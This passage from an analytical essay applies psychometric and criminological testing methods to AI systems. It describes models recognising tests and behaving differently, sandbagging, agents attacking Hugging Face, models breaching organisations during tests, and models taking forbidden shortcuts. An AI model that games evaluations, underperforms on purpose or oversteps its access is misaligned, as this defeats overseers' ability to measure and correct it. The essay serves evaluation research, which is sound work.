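*Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) recommends borrowing psychologists' methods for developing and checking tests, but not the tests themselves. It cites evidence that reversing the order of the questions, which people would hardly notice, can substantially change a model's answers. It also warns that the signs of a trait may not be the same in models as in people. For example, quick thinking is a sign of intelligence in people, but small models usually run faster than large ones without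 being more intelligent.

Romero and colleagues are more willing to use human categories. Their battery includes the five main personality traits, and they cite studies in which giving a model a personality changed its behaviour on later tasks. They accept that human terms can suggest misleading causes, and hope eventually for a measure that suits any kind of system. In *Machine Psychometrics*, a position paper from an AI company, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) argue that testers can measure regularities in a model's behaviour without deciding whether it has a mind. They note that a model may write "I may be wrong" and still be badly overconfident.

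Most of this disagreement disappears if testers use a trait word only as a label for behaviour they have measured. "Risk-averse" usefully describes a model that turns down good gambles in many different settings. It becomes misleading if the tester assumes that the model is anxious, or that it turns down gambles for the reasons a person would. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that their results describe what models did, not why they did it.

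### Models that recognise a test

To measure typical performance, a tester needs subjects who are not thinking about being assessed. The students in Klehe and Anderson's experiment changed their behaviour when someone sat down in the room. Recognising a test is called *evaluation awareness*, and a language model may do it from much subtler signs.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The models' AUC ranged from .76 to .89. For each of the three companies with closed models, the newest model did best. The results depended partly on the method, since questions that revealed one model's awareness sometimes worked badly on another. All the models also tended to judge conversations with Claude as more like real use than conversations with other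 systems.

Training can increase evaluation awareness. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during an experimental training run. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test 20 percent of the time early in training and 80 percent later. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model mentioned tests so often that the results would have been unreliable.

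A model that recognises a test will not necessarily behave differently in it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models changed how often they complied with requests by more than 1 percent depending on the setting they thought they were in. It also cites evidence that a model's behaviour changes little when it says it is in a test. However, *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned about being in a test, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. The effect probably depends on the model and the test's subject.

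If a model does act on its suspicions that it is being tested, the error in the test results can be large. Suppose a model breaks a rule 5 percent of the time when it thinks a situation is real and never when it thinks it is in a test. Suppose also that it recognises 80 percent of tests and mistakes 20 percent of real situations for tests, which roughly corresponds to an AUC of .88. Testers will see it break the rule in 0.2 × 5 = 1 percent of cases, but in real use the rate will be 0.8 × 5 = 4 percent.

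Testers can't correct for this by multiplying their results by four. They don't know how often the model recognised a test, and Li and colleagues point out that a model that recognises one may behave *worse* if it concludes that nothing it does in a simulation has consequences.

More realistic tests would give more accurate results, and a model that could not tell tests from real use would have to behave well in both to pass. Police officers who suspect that any lost wallet might be a test are in the same position. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tried to make their office tasks realistic and found clear mentions of a test in only 11 of 1,680 runs, though a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

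### Deliberate underperformance

A test of maximum performance works only if the subject tries. Van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform. When told to, the models did badly on questions about dangerous topics but normally on others. Like the experiments in which psychologists told people to fake a personality test, this study measured a capability. It does not show how often models would sandbag without being told to.

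The below-chance rule that neuropsychologists use to catch malingerers carries over to AI systems. On 200 questions with four options each, a model that gets 30 or fewer right has probably avoided the correct answers, since guessing would produce about 50. But as with people, the rule misses a model that guesses on purpose, because it scores about the same as one that doesn't know the answers.

AI developers have other options that neuropsychologists lack. They can train a copy of the model on a few examples of the task. If the copy's score rises much more than so little training could explain, the original model probably had most of the ability already. They can also check whether the model scores lower than earlier models in the same series, although a lower score could reflect a real loss of ability in that area.

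Sandbagging could also distort measurements of evaluation awareness. Li and colleagues asked models directly whether a conversation came from a test, and a model could hide its awareness by deliberately giving the wrong answer. They say nobody has yet checked whether models answer such questions honestly.

### Records that go out of date

The VRAG's developers had records of 618 men and about seven years to see who reoffended. AI developers have far more data on each model, but much less time before they replace it. The newest Anthropic model in Li and colleagues' study, published in September 2026, was Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic had released a report on the next version that April.

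A replacement often resembles the model before it, so the older model's records are some guide to the new one. But the five or ten models in a typical comparison are a very small sample, and many were trained on similar data with similar methods. Voudouris and colleagues raise this problem about statistical methods that estimate a model's ability by comparing it with others. If testers add a strong model to the comparison, the estimates for the rest can change even though those models haven't changed.

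A model's record can also go out of date while the model stays the same. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers AI agents (systems that take actions on their own) that work with agents from other organisations. A company can test its agent with simulated partners, but the real ones may behave differently, and new kinds keep appearing. A propensity measured last year may therefore be a poor guide to how the agent will respond to new partners. Parole boards face a milder version of this problem, since any new people a released prisoner meets will still be of a familiar kind.

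Meehl's main point, that a formula is likely to combine the same facts more consistently than an expert does, still holds for AI systems. The formulas that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained are actuarial tools, and they were fairly easy to check because the outcome was known within seconds. For a rare and harmful act, such as sabotage, there may be no outcomes to learn from before the next model is released.

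### Who was the subject?

Testers of humans assume that the person who takes the test is the one who will later do the job. It is less clear that an AI system will be the same in use as it was in testing, because a company that builds a product on a language model usually adds a *system prompt* (a set of standing instructions) and may add filters and tools. Voudouris and colleagues compare the model to a fragile glass and the product to the same glass in a protective box. If a tester drops the box and the glass survives, the tester learns that the glass is safe in the box, but not whether it would survive a fall without it.

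In most of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' tests, a system prompt alone moved a model's measured propensity up or down the scale in the intended order. People's behaviour also varies with the situation, but a manager can't make a cautious clerk reckless just by giving her a paragraph of instructions.

Further training can change the model, as the figures on evaluation awareness show. Testers therefore need to report the model's version, instructions and tools with each result. If any of these changes, the old result is evidence about a similar but different system.

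### Copies that fail together

Many safeguards for human staff, such as the two-person rule at nuclear plants, depend on people acting independently. If a company pairs two copies of the same model, whatever leads one to commit sabotage may well lead the other to do the same. If each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of sabotage, the chance that both would commit it could be as high as one in 1,000, rather than the one in a million expected if they acted independently.

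Copying a model can also make the worst case larger. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model, each with a 1 percent chance of leaking data on a given day. If the copies are independent, about ten will leak data each day, and almost never more than 30. If they all respond to the same trigger, there may be no leaks for 99 days and 1,000 on the next. The average is the same, but a company that had prepared for ten leaks a day would be unable to handle 1,000 at once.

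In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. The rest did not, so copies of a model do not always act alike. The agents had also been exchanging messages, so it is hard to tell how much the 700 acted alike because they were copies and how much because they influenced each other. Either explanation is a problem for a safeguard that assumes agents act independently.

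### Barriers, and planning for capability alone

Situational crime prevention and design basis threats do not require measuring propensity, which makes them attractive for AI systems. A company can withhold the passwords, tools or internet access that a model would need to do harm, but this works only while those restrictions are effective. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. The attack on Hugging Face also began in a test.

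Car thieves took about ten years to get past the engine immobiliser. A barrier against AI systems may fail sooner if the systems become more capable every few months. Barriers can also change incentives. In the office tasks, models took the forbidden shortcut most often when the official route was closed. A company that restricts what a model can do therefore needs to leave it an acceptable way to finish its work or report that it can't. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave the two Gemini models an approved way to report the problem, shortcuts on the three most affected tasks fell from 13 of 18 runs to 4.

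*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* observes that the less a company knows about the conditions its agents will face, the more it has to rely on evaluating their capability. As capability rises, this approach leads planners to expect greater losses. Suppose a company's safeguards would stop 90 percent of one model's attempts to cause some harm, but only 50 percent of a stronger model's. If planners assume every model will try, the loss they expect rises from 10 to 50 percent of the possible harm, even if the stronger model is actually 100 times less likely to try.

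The owner of a nuclear plant can also keep out most outsiders without hurting the business much. But a company uses an AI system because it can write code, handle files or send payments, and those same abilities would often let it do harm, so removing them makes the system safer but less useful.

### Advantages over testing people

Some long-standing problems in testing people are much easier to solve with AI systems. To rule out a misconduct rate of one in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 clean trials. A bank clerk who provided one trial each working day, 250 days a year, would take 120 years to complete them. A developer can run 30,000 trials of a model in far less time, and no trial needs to affect the next, because each can start from the same state. The result still depends on whether the trials resemble the situations that matter.

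Developers can also make comparisons that courts can't make in entrapment cases. A court doesn't know how many ordinary people would accept a $50,000 bribe, but a tester can offer a model bribes ranging from $5 to $50 million and repeat each offer 1,000 times. In *Jacobson*, the justices disagreed about whether 26 months of letters had revealed a predisposition or created one. A tester could send the letters to one copy of a model and not to another, then make both the same offer.

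Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that a simple formula applied to this activity could tell test prompts from real-use prompts in all six models it examined, with an AUC above .7. Li and colleagues cite other researchers who altered the internal activity related to test awareness and found that the models' safety-related behaviour changed. This is stronger evidence than a polygraph provides, because a polygraph examiner cannot switch off an examinee's fear to see whether her answers change.

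Internal measurements have some of the polygraph's weaknesses too. A signal that accompanies deception in an experiment may have another cause elsewhere, and if deception is rare, even an accurate detector will mostly flag honest responses. Outside researchers can't examine the internal activity of most leading commercial models, because the companies don't give them access.

Some rules that limit tests of people may serve no purpose for AI systems. Entrapment law and the American ban on character evidence both help protect people from unfair punishment. A developer who tempts a model usually wants to correct it or decide whether to release it, not to punish it. The developer can also restrict the model without proving it guilty of anything, and can consider its whole record. This reasoning would be weaker if AI systems turned out to have interests that deserved protection.

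The courts' other reason for caution is that yielding to a strong inducement is poor evidence of an ordinary propensity, and this applies to models as much as to people. If a tester has to try 5,000 elaborate scenarios before a model does something harmful, the tester may have found a real weakness but has learned very little about how often the model would do the same thing in normal use.
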